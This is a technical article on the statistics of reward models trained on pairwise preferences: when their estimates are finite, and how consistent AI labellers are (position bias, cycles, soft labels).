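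In the third comparison, the winner is one unit lower on both features, so z = (−1, −1). A separating w would need w₁ ≥ 0, w₂ ≥ 0 and −w₁ − w₂ ≥ 0, but only w = (0, 0) satisfies all three. The data are no longer separable, so a finite estimate exists. The three difference vectors sum to zero, which is the cancellation described above with every multiplier equal to 1.

If each of these six responses had its own free score, they would form three unrelated pairs with infinite gaps. When the scores share two weights instead, the likelihood is the same as for a three-item tournament in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Here w₁ is the gap between A and B, and w₂ is the gap between B and C. With one comparison of each kind, the estimate of (w₁, w₂) is (0, 0) and every fitted probability is one half, as in the perfect cycle.

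Now suppose the first two kinds of comparison occur ten times each, perhaps on twenty different prompts, and the third still occurs once. By symmetry, both weights equal some number a. Setting the slope of the log-likelihood to zero gives

20(1 − σ(a)) = 2σ(2a).

Substituting x = e^a gives x³ − 9x² − 10 = 0. The solution is x ≈ 9.12, so the estimate is near (2.21, 2.21). The model gives each of the twenty ordinary results a probability of 0.90 and the odd result a probability of 0.012.

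| Difference vectors | Separable? | Estimate of (w₁, w₂) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | Completely | None: both weights grow without limit |
| (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0) | Quasi-separable | None: w₁ is 0, w₂ grows without limit |
| (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1) | No | (0, 0) |
| The same, with the first two ten times each | No | (2.21, 2.21) |
| The same, with the first two a hundred times each | No | (4.60, 4.60) |

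In the second row, the conflict between (1, 0) and (−1, 0) determines the first weight but does not constrain the second. In the last row, one comparison out of 201 sets the scale of every reward the model computes, including rewards for responses no labeller has seen.

### How many comparisons a linear reward needs

Whether a real dataset contains enough conflict depends on the number of weights, the number of comparisons and how predictable the labels are. Thomas Cover answered this in the 1960s for purely random labels.

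List the two responses of each pair in a fixed order, so that the label only determines the sign of the difference vector. N comparisons then have 2^N possible sets of labels. Cover's theorem says that the number of separable sets is

C(N, d) = 2 · [the sum of the binomial coefficients (N−1 choose k) for k from 0 to d − 1].

The theorem requires only that the vectors be in general position, meaning that no d of them are linearly dependent. *On the probability of linear separability through intrinsic volumes* (2024) traces the formula back to the geometer Ludwig Schläfli. For three vectors in two dimensions, the formula gives 2(1 + 2) = 6 separable sets out of 8. The two exceptions in the example above are the set (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, −1) and the same set with every vector reversed.

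*Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) outlines Cover's proof, which adds one comparison at a time. Each separable set of labels for the first N comparisons remains separable with at least one of the two labels for the new comparison. Both labels work exactly when some separating w is perpendicular to the new vector. Requiring w to be perpendicular to it removes one dimension, so this happens for C(N, d − 1) of the sets. Therefore

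C(N + 1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d − 1).

If a coin toss decides each label, all 2^N sets of labels are equally likely, and the chance of separable data is C(N, d)/2^N. This equals the chance of getting at most d − 1 heads in N − 1 tosses. The data are always separable when there are no more comparisons than weights, and the chance is exactly one half when there are twice as many comparisons as weights. With 100 weights, it is 93% for 180 comparisons, 50% for 200 and 9% for 220. The drop becomes sharper as d grows, so for large models the data become separable almost exactly when the number of weights exceeds half the number of comparisons.

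The features can come from a network of any complexity, as long as it stays fixed. *Separation Capacity of Scattering Networks* (2026) explains that for vectors in general position, the number of separable sets depends only on the number of features and the number of points. There are fewer separable sets when the vectors are not in general position, according to *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026). The difference vectors of a tournament with many repeated opponents are an example of such vectors, since A − B, B − C and C − A sum to zero.

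Real labels are not coin tosses, and predictable labels conflict less often. Candès and Sur worked out how much this matters under the following assumptions, stated here for comparisons:

- The difference vectors are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero.
- The labels follow a Bradley-Terry model whose true reward is linear in the same features.
- The numbers of weights and comparisons both grow, with the ratio d/N approaching a constant.

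Let γ be the standard deviation of the true reward gaps. Candès and Sur prove that there is a threshold h(γ) such that a finite estimate almost certainly exists if d/N is below it and almost certainly does not if d/N is above it. The threshold is

h(γ) = the minimum over t of E[(tV − Z)₊²],

where (a)₊ means a if a is positive and zero otherwise. Z is a standard normal variable, and V = YX, where X is another standard normal variable and Y is 1 with probability σ(γX) and −1 otherwise. When γ is zero, the minimum is at t = 0 and equals one half, which agrees with Cover. As γ grows, the threshold falls towards zero.

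The table gives 1/h(γ), the number of comparisons per weight above which a finite estimate exists, computed numerically from the formula. The middle column gives the share of labels that favour the response with the higher true reward.

| Standard deviation of true gaps, γ | Labels that match the true order | Comparisons needed per weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.0 |
| 2 | 78% | 2.9 |
| 5 | 89% | 5.4 |
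| 10 | 95% | 10 |
| Infinite | 100% | No number is enough |

When labels are very predictable, the number of comparisons needed per weight is close to γ. Doubling every true gap therefore roughly doubles the amount of data needed.

In simulations with 4,000 observations, Candès and Sur found that the maximum likelihood estimate stopped existing at the predicted ratio of variables to observations. When the labels were coin tosses, the estimate existed in every run with a ratio below one half.

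It is less certain how far this applies to reward models. If both responses to a prompt come from the same language model, their feature differences can be expected to average zero, but they may not be Gaussian. Tang and Ye extend the result to elliptical distributions, a family that includes the Gaussian and some distributions with heavier tails. They also warn that the formula can fail outside its assumptions, for example with log-normal features. A labeller's preferences also may not be linear in the features.

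As a rough guide, if developers trained only the last layer of a language model whose final representation has 4,096 numbers, they would need more than about 8,200 comparisons to get a finite estimate from coin-toss labels. They would need about 41,000 if 95% of the labels matched a true linear reward. Datasets of that size are not unusual, so a reward model trained this way may well have a finite estimate, but developers usually train the rest of the network too.

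### Networks that can fit every label

When training also changes the features, the reward is w · φ_θ(x, y), where θ stands for all the parameters below the last layer. This is no longer logistic regression, and the log-likelihood is not concave in the parameters, but one direction of the earlier argument still holds. If some setting of the parameters ranks every training pair correctly, scaling up w brings the loss arbitrarily close to zero, so the loss has no minimiser. The data are then effectively separable, whether or not training reaches such a ranking.

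The condition is then that the network can rank every training pair correctly. Fisch and colleagues point out that language models can have billions of parameters, far more than there are comparisons, and argue that their assumption of disjoint pairs with separate parameters is more realistic than it looks. Cover's threshold does not strictly apply to such networks, because it is based on the number of weights on fixed features. It still suggests how easily a large network might rank every pair correctly, since even a linear model with as many weights as comparisons can fit any labels if the difference vectors are in general position.

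A network cannot fit contradictory labels. If A beat B once and B beat A once, no function of the text can score each above the other. A cycle among three responses to one prompt has the same effect. These contradictions keep some reward gaps finite, but a sufficiently flexible network confines the effect to the responses involved. If the network can assign any set of rewards to the training responses, its likelihood is that of a tabular model, and Ford's condition applies to each prompt separately. One pair with contradictory labels among a thousand pairs then has a finite gap, and the other 999 gaps are still infinite.

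This differs from the two-feature example, where a single odd result fixed the scale of every reward. The more flexible the network, the less one comparison constrains another. Most reward models probably lie between these extremes, because a network that could fit every label separately still tends to give similar texts similar rewards during training.

Sun and colleagues prove that a feed-forward network applied to fixed embeddings learns the true preference probabilities as the number of comparisons grows. They assume that the true probabilities vary smoothly with the embedding, that the network's size stays within certain limits, and that training gets close to the lowest possible loss. They also cap their measure of error, because the usual Kullback-Leibler divergence can become infinite when a fitted probability is too close to 0 or 1.

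Apart from logarithmic factors, the theorem's error bound shrinks like N^(−k/(k + d)), where d is the size of the embedding and k reflects how smooth and regular the true probabilities are. With k = 4 and d = 4,096, a million times as many comparisons would reduce this factor by only 1.3%. The theorem shows that sharing parameters can work in principle, but gives no useful guarantee for embeddings of that size.

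### Chance and certainty

A separable dataset can come from two kinds of labeller. The first kind has true preference probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, so the true reward gaps are finite. The estimate is infinite only because the sample contains too few cases where the labeller chose the response with the lower true reward. The second kind has probabilities of exactly 0 or 1. Fisch and colleagues observe that if the true probability of preferring one response is 1, the Bradley-Terry model makes the true reward gap infinite as well. An infinite estimate is then correct, and more data will not make it finite.

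Repeated labels on the same pair distinguish the two labellers. If a labeller prefers A with probability 0.9, there is a 35% chance that ten labels all agree and about a 1% chance that 44 do. A labeller who prefers A with probability 1 will always choose A.

When labellers are noisy, any new comparisons, including those on new prompts, help make the estimate finite for a linear reward with few weights, because they all depend on the same weights. New pairs with one label each don't help a network that can fit every label, since each pair only adds another score gap that can grow without limit. Such a network needs repeated labels for the same pairs, or several comparisons among the same responses, so that the labels can contradict each other.

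If a labeller follows a total order for each prompt, its labels never contradict each other, even when comparisons are repeated. A finite estimate can then exist only if the model cannot express the labeller's order. The two-feature example could have come from such a labeller. In that case, the estimate of (2.21, 2.21) would exist only because no linear combination of the two features matches the labeller's preferences. A fitted probability of 0.90 would measure how poorly the features describe those preferences, not how often the labeller's answers vary. Adding a third feature might remove the conflict and leave no finite estimate.

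The usual justification for the Bradley-Terry loss allows for labellers of this kind. In Sun and colleagues' account, each labeller is deterministic, adding a personal bias to the true reward of each response and always picking the response with the higher total. The preference probabilities lie between 0 and 1 because different people have different biases, and they take the logistic form if the difference between two biases follows a logistic distribution.

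That account fits a crowd of human labellers reasonably well. But if one labeller judges every pair, the biases are fixed numbers added to the rewards, and the labels for each prompt follow a total order unless two of the sums are equal. A developer who replaces the crowd with a single AI labeller may therefore remove the randomness that kept the true reward gaps finite. In practice, this depends on how often the AI labeller's labels contradict each other.

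## How close AI labellers come to a total order

An AI labeller's answers can contradict each other in three ways, which studies often combine into a single measure of inconsistency. The labeller may answer differently when it sees the same prompt again. It may change its answer when the two responses swap places in the prompt. Or its answers about several pairs may form a cycle. The corresponding properties are repeatability, order-independence and transitivity, and a lack of each changes the win graph differently:

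- If a labeller prefers A to B on one occasion and B to A on another, the reversal adds a return arrow, which makes the gap between A and B finite.
- If the choice depends on the order of the responses, asking in both orders also produces a return arrow. Asking in one order hides the problem, because the pair then has only one label.
- If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the cycle connects these three responses. It does nothing for a response that beats all three or loses to all three.

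A labeller with all three properties follows a total order, so its labels are separable.

None of these properties guarantees the others. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) describes two extreme cases. One labeller draws a new random ranking for every run and answers according to it. It never produces a cycle within a run, but two runs disagree on half of all pairs on average. The other labeller gives the same answers in every run, some of which form a cycle. Repeating the comparisons soon connects the first labeller's whole win graph but adds no edges to the second's.

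### Position bias as an order effect

Many language models favour whichever response comes first in the prompt, or whichever comes second. Researchers call this position bias. Butler and Whelan's order-effect version of the Bradley-Terry model describes it by giving the item in first place a bonus a:

P(i beats j when i comes first) = σ(r_i − r_j + a).

A negative a favours the second position.

Suppose a deterministic labeller scores A at 2, B at 1 and C at 0, adds 1.5 to whichever response comes first, and picks the response with the higher total. It picks A over C in either order, because the gap of 2 is larger than the bonus. A and B differ by only 1, as do B and C, so in those pairs it picks whichever comes first.

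If a developer asks about every pair in both orders and fits the ordinary model, the win graph has arrows both ways between A and B and between B and C. It is strongly connected, so a finite estimate exists. By symmetry the two neighbouring gaps are equal. Calling them d and setting A's expected wins equal to its three actual wins gives

2σ(d) + 2σ(2d) = 3,

and so d ≈ 0.76. The model gives A a 68% chance of beating B and an 82% chance of beating C, although the labeller never answered at random and A beat C every time.

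With the order effect added, the model has no finite estimate. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 with a bonus of 1.5 give the chosen response a strictly higher total in all six comparisons, so the data are completely separable. As in the two-feature example, the ordinary model has a finite estimate only because it cannot represent the labeller's choices. Its reward scale therefore depends on the size of the bonus relative to the gaps between the labeller's scores, not on uncertainty about which response is better.

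What reaches the reward model depends on how the developer handles the two orders. Averaging them gives a label of 1 if A wins both times, 0 if B does, and ½ if the answers disagree. A label of ½ contributes

−½ log σ(Δ) − ½ log σ(−Δ)

to the loss, which is half a win for each side, so it acts as a return arrow. Discarding the disagreements removes these arrows. In the example, only A's wins over C would remain, and they are separable.

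A developer may instead ask about each pair once, with the two responses in random order. In the example, B then beats A half the time, C beats B half the time, and A always beats C. The three labels form a cycle a quarter of the time, although the labeller's underlying scores have no cycle. Otherwise the labels follow a total order.

### How often swapping the responses changes the answer

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested 13 language models as labellers. They collected six answers to each of 650 questions and asked each model to compare all 15 pairs of answers in both orders, with ties allowed. In the easy set, the six answers came from models of very different ability. In the hard set, all six came from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The hard set is closer to reward-model training, where the responses being compared often come from the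 same policy.

They also calculated how many of the 30 answers per question would have to change for all of them to fit a ranking, with ties allowed. Each pair whose two orders disagree needs at least one change, so order disagreements alone account for a part of the total equal to 15 times the disagreement rate.

| Labeller | Pairs where the orders disagree, easy set | Same, hard set | Changes needed, hard set | Changes due to order disagreements alone |
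|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% | 4.08 | 3.75 |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.6% | 38.8% | 6.08 | 5.82 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% | 6.70 | 6.54 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 16.0% | 46.0% | 7.76 | 6.90 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.1% | 57.3% | 8.87 | 8.60 |
| People | 14.5% | 33.2% | 6.52 | 4.98 |

The disagreement rate is much higher on the hard set. The order-effect model predicts this, because a fixed bonus matters most when the responses are close. For every model in the table, order disagreements account for nearly all of the distance from a ranking. The calculation may slightly understate the role of cycles, because it can resolve each disagreement in whichever direction avoids one.

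The human figures come from 20 graduate students who judged a sample of 50 questions. Different students judged the two orders of each pair, so the 33.2% reflects disagreement between people as well as any position bias. Order disagreements also explain less of the human total, leaving about 1.5 changes per question unexplained, compared with less than 0.2 for GPT-5-Chat.

The models ran at their default temperature, which makes their answers partly random, so some order disagreements may just be random variation. Randomness probably explains only a small part. The error analysis by Feng and colleagues assumes that a single answer rarely differs from the model's most likely one, and their published bound is what 30 answers would give if each differed 3% of the time. Two such answers would disagree at most about 6% of the time, far less than 25%. Feng and colleagues also repeated the test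 ten times with two Qwen models, and the overall disagreement rate barely changed. The average is therefore reproducible, but individual labels could still change from run to run.

How a developer asks for labels therefore matters as much as which model they use. When the developer averages the labels from the two orders, at most 56% of GPT-5-Chat's labels on the hard set are exactly 0 or 1. Asking once per pair gives a clear choice unless the model calls a tie, and the model would probably make most of the same choices if asked again in the same order. Only asking once per pair fits Lambert's description of AI preference data as low-noise.

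### How common cycles are

Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, looked for cycles among summaries. Four models compared eight summaries of each of 30 documents, judging every pair three times on each of four criteria. On coherence, the share of each document's 56 triples that formed a cycle ranged from 0.8% for Llama-3.1-70B to 4.1% for Mistral-Small-3.1. Deciding each pair by coin toss would give 25%.

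The cycles were concentrated in a few documents. Mistral-Small-3.1 averaged 2.3 cycles per document, but half of its documents had none, and one had 17. A set of eight items can have at most 20 cyclic triples, and at most 14 if its win graph is not strongly connected. The document with 17 must therefore have a strongly connected win graph, which gives all eight summaries a finite estimate. In the half without cycles, the model's choices followed a total order, so a single label per pair would leave every gap infinite. Across the four models, between 50% and 67% of documents had no cycle for coherence. Cycles were more common for fluency, and Llama-3.1-70B had them in two thirds of documents.

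*LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) reports higher rates of intransitivity for long answers to questions: 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4-Scout and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each label was the majority of three responses from the model at temperature zero. But these rates have a different denominator, because they count only triples whose labels contain a chain in which A beats B and B beats C. Every cyclic triple contains a chain with B in the middle, but if the letters are assigned at random, only one in three transitive triples does. Under that assumption, a reported rate of q corresponds to a cyclic share of q/(3 − 2q) among all triples. The three rates then become 1.6%, 4.4% and 5.7%, much closer to those of Gupta and Kumar.

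Pokharel and colleagues had three small models compare people instead of texts. The models chose which of two households was more vulnerable to homelessness, or which of two emergency patients to treat first. The four datasets had between 325 and 698 cases, and the models compared a random 40% of the pairs. They report a coefficient of consistency, which is 1 when there are no cycles and 0 when there are as many as possible. The table shows this coefficient converted to a share of triples.

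| Labeller | Cyclic share of triples | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.8% | Gupta and Kumar, coherence |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.4% | Gupta and Kumar, coherence |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 2.2% | Gupta and Kumar, coherence |
| Mistral-Small-3.1 | 4.1% | Gupta and Kumar, coherence |
| GPT-4o | about 1.6% | Jahan and colleagues, converted |
| Llama-4-Scout | about 4.4% | Jahan and colleagues, converted |
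| Gemini 2.5 Flash | about 5.7% | Jahan and colleagues, converted |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.8–3.4% | Pokharel and colleagues, converted |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 3.7–4.6% | Pokharel and colleagues, converted |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.0–5.2% on three datasets | Pokharel and colleagues, converted |

At these rates, a prompt with only a few responses rarely has a finite estimate. With two responses, a cycle is impossible. With four responses and one label per pair, the win graph is strongly connected only if two of the four triples are cyclic. If 2% of triples are cyclic, the average prompt has 0.08 cyclic triples, so at most 4% of prompts can have two. If 5% are cyclic, at most 10% of prompts can, so a tabular model would have no finite estimate for at least nine prompts in ten, even with one of the less consistent labellers in the table.

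Pokharel and colleagues measured agreement between runs by ranking all the cases twice, each time from a separate random sample of pairs. The two rankings put between 93% and 97% of pairs in the same order. Qwen2.5-7B had the highest agreement between runs on all four datasets but the most cycles on three of them, so neither measure can replace the other. The agreement also depends on how many pairs each run samples, so it doesn't measure how often a model would give the same label if shown the same pair again.

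They also argue that the models' contradictions don't follow the Bradley-Terry pattern, but their evidence doesn't support this. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if items have evenly spaced scores, adding more items at the same spacing lowers the share of triples that are cyclic, because cycles arise mostly among close neighbours and most triples include distant items. In their data, the share stayed constant as the number of items grew. However, they varied this number by drawing random subsets of the same cases. A random triple from a random subset is a random triple from the full set, so the expected share would stay constant for any labeller, including one that follows the Bradley-Terry model.

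### Rates that count ties as violations

Some published rates of "non-transitivity" are many times higher than these because they count violations involving ties. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, asked models about each pair in both orders and recorded a tie when the two answers disagreed. They counted a violation when three responses formed a cycle, or when A tied with B and B tied with C but A did not tie with C. Ties caused most of the violations. For GPT-4o, 11.7% of sets of four responses and 24.3% of sets of five contained at least one violation.

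In *ELSPR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a graph of wins between responses, with arrows both ways between two responses if the labeller's verdict changed with the order in which they were shown. They then looked for strongly connected components of at least three responses, excluding those in which every pair was tied. With Qwen2.5-Max as the labeller and responses from seven models to each prompt, 68% of responses belonged to such a component. This figure counts responses rather than triples, and a component can include many responses that are in no strict cycle.

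These measures can differ widely. For example, the imaginary labeller with a bonus of 1.5 for first place has perfectly transitive underlying scores and always repeats its answers.

| Measure | Result for the imaginary labeller |
|---|---|
| Cyclic triples, both orders asked, disagreements treated as ties | 0% |
| Cyclic triples, one random order per pair | 25% on average |
| Pairs where the orders disagree | 67% |
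| Sets with a violation in *TrustJudge* | 100% |
| Responses in a non-transitive component in *ELSPR* | 100% |

The component measure is the most useful of these for judging whether a finite estimate exists, because it treats order disagreements as return arrows, as the averaged labels do. If a developer averages the two orders, a tabular model has finite gaps within each of Qwen2.5-Max's components but still has infinite gaps between them. A high share of connected responses therefore does not mean that 68% of prompts have a finite estimate, since a single response that wins or loses every comparison in both orders prevents one.

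### Whether stronger models contradict themselves less

Larger models are often more consistent, but not always. In *TrustJudge*, the share of four-response sets with a violation fell from 32.4% for Llama-3.2-3B to 20.3% for Llama-3.1-8B and 7.2% for Llama-3.1-70B, but Gemma 2 was more consistent with 9 billion parameters than with 27 billion. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most consistent of the 13 models that Feng and colleagues tested, but the small Qwen3-4B was more consistent than GPT-5-Chat on both sets. Gemini 2.5 Flash came second in those tests but had the most cycles of the three models that Jahan and colleagues tested.

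Results are also mixed on whether reasoning makes labellers more consistent. Feng and colleagues found that gpt-oss-120b became more consistent when they raised its reasoning effort. But Wang and colleagues found violations in 44.6% of four-response sets for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, more than twice the rate for Llama-3.1-8B. They suspect that training on mathematical reasoning damaged the DeepSeek model's ability to judge.

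All these models date from 2025 or earlier. The figures for GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and the other 2024 models are already out of date, and the figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-Chat may not describe the labellers that developers use at the end of 2026. If the trend with model size in the Llama family holds more widely, newer labellers come closer to a total order.

Developers can also reduce contradictions without a stronger model. When Feng and colleagues had the labeller write one set of criteria per question and apply it to every pair, order disagreements fell by 16% and the distance from a ranking fell by 11%. Combining the answers of three models helped slightly, but making copies of one model debate each other usually made things worse.

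Yu and colleagues cleaned the labels by ranking the responses within each component by number of wins and keeping only the labels that agreed with the ranking, about 80% of the data. With a labeller trained on the cleaned data, 50.5% of responses were in non-transitive components, against 64.3% with one trained on the raw data. The labeller trained on cleaned data also agreed slightly more often with people. Applying the same filter to a reward model's data may well improve the labels, but it would also remove every contradiction and leave the data separable, so the rewards would have no finite maximum likelihood estimate.

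### From an answer to a training target

An AI labeller's answer must be converted to a number before it can enter the Bradley-Terry loss. The simplest method uses the written choice as a hard label, with a target of 1 for the winner. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, describe reading the written answer as the usual practice in work with AI judges. But a language model also assigns a probability to each possible next word or symbol. A developer can use the probabilities of "A" and "B" as a soft label, for which the best-fitting reward gap is finite. Wang, Zhang and Choi cite two 2024 projects, by Lee and colleagues and by Zhai and colleagues, that trained models on such probabilities.

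These soft labels can be almost as hard as written choices, especially if the model reasons before answering (chain of thought). On the RewardBench test set, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's choice between two responses averaged 0.065 without chain of thought and 0.002 with it. If the less likely option has probability q, the standard deviation is √(q(1 − q)), so these averages correspond to q of about 0.4% and 0.0004%. With these probabilities as training targets, the best-fitting reward gaps would be about 5.5 and 12.4.

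Individual pairs vary around these averages, and the effect depends on the model. For Llama-3.1-8B, the standard deviation fell only from 0.318 to 0.215.

A model that reasons before it answers has usually settled on the better response by the time it writes its choice, so the final probability depends on that particular chain of thought, and another attempt might have reached the opposite conclusion. A probability of 0.99999 after chain of thought is not evidence that the labeller would repeat its answer 99,999 times in 100,000. Wang and colleagues found that chain of thought also made severe position bias more common. Removing it made GPT-4o more accurate on RewardBench, but usually made the small models they tested worse at choosing between two responses.

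Bai and colleagues met the same problem in 2022, in *Constitutional AI*. Without chain of thought, they used the labeller's probabilities directly as soft labels. With chain of thought, the probabilities were close to 0 or 1, and policies trained with those labels gave more extreme responses, so they clamped the probabilities to between 40% and 60%. For a pair considered alone, this limits the best-fitting reward gap to log(0.6/0.4), about 0.4, in either direction. The clamp gave the rewards a finite scale, but the developers' choice of limits determined that scale, rather than the labeller's preferences.

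Developers who ask in both orders also have to choose when to combine the answers. They can take a choice from each order and average the two, which gives ½ when the choices disagree, or they can average the probabilities first and pick the more likely winner. When Wang and colleagues tested both methods on Llama-3.1-8B with chain of thought and ties allowed, averaging the probabilities first raised its accuracy on RewardBench from 56.7% to 73.1%, because the model was often more confident in one order than in the other, and the difference favoured the better response.

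In *TrustJudge*, summing the probabilities from both orders in a similar way reduced GPT-4o's violations from 11.7% to 2.8% of four-response sets. This makes the labels more accurate and consistent, but keeping only the winner as a hard label then replaces most of the ½ labels with 0s and 1s. A developer can avoid this by using the averaged probability as the target.

Some labellers score each response or rank a whole list instead of comparing two responses directly, and the developer then converts the scores or rankings into pairs. When Wang and colleagues used such scores to select data for direct preference optimisation, a 100-point scale gave better policies than a 5-point one.

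Such scores can disagree with the same model's direct comparisons. Feng and colleagues found that GPT-5-Chat's scores matched its pairwise choices for 78% of pairs in the easy set and only 42% in the hard set. But pairs made from one set of scores contain no cycles or reversals, just like pairs made from a single ranking. Only ties can create return arrows, and a finer scale removes most ties. When Wang and colleagues rounded GPT-4o's average scores to a 99-point scale instead of a 9-point one, the share of tied pairs fell from 16% to 3%.

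## What reward gaps mean when the labeller makes few errors

The Bradley-Terry model infers how much better one response is from how often the labeller picks the other one. Call the response that the labeller picks less often the worse one, and let ε be the share of labels that favour it. Setting σ(Δ) equal to 1 − ε and solving for the gap gives

Δ = ln((1 − ε)/ε).

| Error rate ε | Reward gap Δ | Labels needed to estimate the gap to within about 0.2 |
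|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.85 | 480 |
| 0.1 | 2.20 | 1,100 |
| 0.01 | 4.60 | 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 6.91 | 100,000 |
| 0 | Infinite | No number is enough |

The last column allows for two standard errors, where the standard error of the gap estimated from n labels is about 1/√(nε(1 − ε)). When a labeller makes few errors, the estimated gap depends heavily on those few labels. In a set of 1,000 labels, a second error lowers the gap by 0.69, while a 101st error lowers it by only 0.01.

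If a labeller makes no errors, its labels determine the order of the responses but not the size of the gaps between their rewards. For example, if it always prefers A to B and B to C, scores of 3, 2 and 1 agree with every label, and so do scores of 300, 2 and 1.

### A spelling mistake and a dangerous answer

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) describes two pairs of responses. In one pair, the responses differ only by an obvious spelling mistake. In the other, one response gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerously wrong medical advice. Nearly everyone would pick the better response in both pairs.

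Suppose a labeller judges each pair m times and never makes a mistake. If the spelling pair has a reward gap of s and the medical pair has a gap of g, the likelihood is σ(s)^m · σ(g)^m. Swapping s and g doesn't change the likelihood, so gaps of 1 for spelling and 10 for medicine fit the data as well as 10 for spelling and 1 for medicine.

If labellers made some errors on both pairs, both gaps would be finite, but the more serious pair might not have the larger gap. Labellers without medical training might miss the dangerous advice 10% of the time and the spelling mistake only 1% of the time. The medical gap would then be 2.2 and the spelling gap 4.6. An error rate measures how reliably labellers can tell two responses apart, which may have little to do with how much the difference matters.

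This becomes a problem when training has to accept a worse response on one prompt to get a better one on another. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm that is given only which response won can always choose the best policy from a given set. Their proof uses two policies, each better than the other on one prompt. Two developers may agree about which response is better on each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more. Their labels are identical, so the algorithm chooses the same policy for both, and that policy is wrong for one of them.

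They also tested this with policies that differed on only three prompts, so that labellers could say directly which policy they preferred. Training only on which response won favoured the preferred policy in 83% of 401 cases. Training on how much the labellers said they would pay for the better response favoured it in 90%.

### What comparisons can determine

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) ask in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* which reward functions would remain possible after unlimited data. No learning method can distinguish two reward functions that would produce exactly the same data. In their setting, an agent takes a series of actions, and a labeller compares whole series by their total reward.

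Comparisons reveal more about rewards when the labeller errs exactly as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, with a known noise level, than when the labeller never errs. With unlimited noisy comparisons, each pair of series comes up often enough to reveal its error rate, and the formula above converts that rate into the reward gap. If the labeller never errs, multiplying every reward by the same positive number changes no answer, and in some environments neither do many other changes that preserve the order.

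In other environments, even an error-free labeller's choices reveal all the rewards up to a common factor, because the agent collects a reward at each step and the labeller can compare one large reward with the sum of several small ones. A reward model gives each whole response a single number, so there are no per-step rewards to compare in this way.

Skalse and colleagues stress that the advantage of noise depends on its exact form. If a labeller erred on 1% of labels for every pair, regardless of how close the responses were, the formula would give every pair a gap of 4.6. Three ranked responses cannot all be 4.6 apart, because the gap between the first and third must equal the sum of the other two gaps. The fitted gaps would still be finite, but they would reflect the model's assumption about errors.

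An error-free labeller's choices can reveal the relative sizes of reward gaps if some options have uncertain outcomes. For example, a developer could offer a choice between correcting the spelling mistake for certain and correcting the medical advice with probability p. If the labeller maximises expected reward and switches to the medical correction at p = 1%, the medical gap is 100 times the spelling gap. Skalse and colleagues show that choices between such lotteries determine the total rewards up to an added constant and a common positive factor, so they determine the ratios of the gaps but not the reward scale.

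Laidlaw and Russell (2021) reach a similar conclusion for everyday decisions in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*. Suppose an official must decide whether to quarantine a traveller who has a disease with probability q. Let c be the loss from quarantining a healthy traveller and 1 − c the loss from releasing a sick one. The official minimises the expected loss by quarantining whenever q is at least c.

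If a perfect test has already settled the matter, q is 0 or 1, and officials with very different values of c make the same decisions. When travellers have symptoms but no test result, the value of q at which the official starts to quarantine them reveals c. Laidlaw and Russell prove that

ln(2/δ)/(p·h)

decisions are enough to locate c to within h with probability 1 − δ, where p is roughly the density of cases near c. If q is spread evenly between 0 and 1, about 370 decisions locate c to within 0.01 with 95% probability. Without uncertainty, no number of decisions is enough.

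The official in this example never chooses at random. The uncertainty is about the traveller's health, whereas the Bradley-Terry model relies on randomness in the labeller's answers. Laidlaw and Russell's result therefore does not imply that a noisier labeller is better.

### When error-free labels are better

However, there is a good argument that error-free comparisons are more informative than noisy ones. *Learning Parametric Distributions from Samples and Preferences* (Jourdan, Yüce and Flammarion, 2025) studies estimating an unknown parameter from labelled pairs of random samples. With n pairs, the error of the usual estimators shrinks like 1/√n if the labels are noisy, but it can shrink like 1/n if they are error-free.

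Their simplest example is a normal distribution with variance 1 and unknown mean θ. The labeller prefers whichever sample has the higher probability density, which is the one closer to θ, so each label shows which side of the pair's midpoint θ is on. After n pairs, θ must lie between the nearest midpoint below it and the nearest one above it.

| Pairs, n | Typical error of the sample mean | Average width of the interval left by error-free labels |
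|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.035 |
| 10,000 | 0.007 | 0.00035 |

This works for much the same reason as the quarantine example. The answers have no noise, the questions fall at many points along a known scale, and the questions closest to the switching point locate it precisely.

Skalse et al. and Jourdan et al. are both right because they study different quantities. Jourdan et al. assume that the form of the reward is known and that no two parameter values produce the same preferences. The reward scale violates the second assumption, since doubling every reward changes no preference. In the normal example, the known variance fixes the scale. If the variance were also unknown, error-free comparisons would still locate the mean but give no information about the variance, because the sample closer to the mean has the higher density whatever the variance is.

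Jourdan and colleagues give the exponential distribution as a case where the assumption fails. Smaller samples have a higher density whatever the distribution's rate, so the comparison labels would be the same for every rate. A follow-up paper, *Learning Distributions from Samples and Qualities* (Jourdan and Flammarion, 2026), replaces comparisons with labels that mark each sample as good if its density exceeds a known threshold. The largest sample that counts as good depends on the rate, so these labels leave at most two possible rates, and the samples themselves can be used to tell which is right. Threshold labels can therefore provide information that comparisons can't, although Jourdan and Flammarion also give an example where comparisons provide more.

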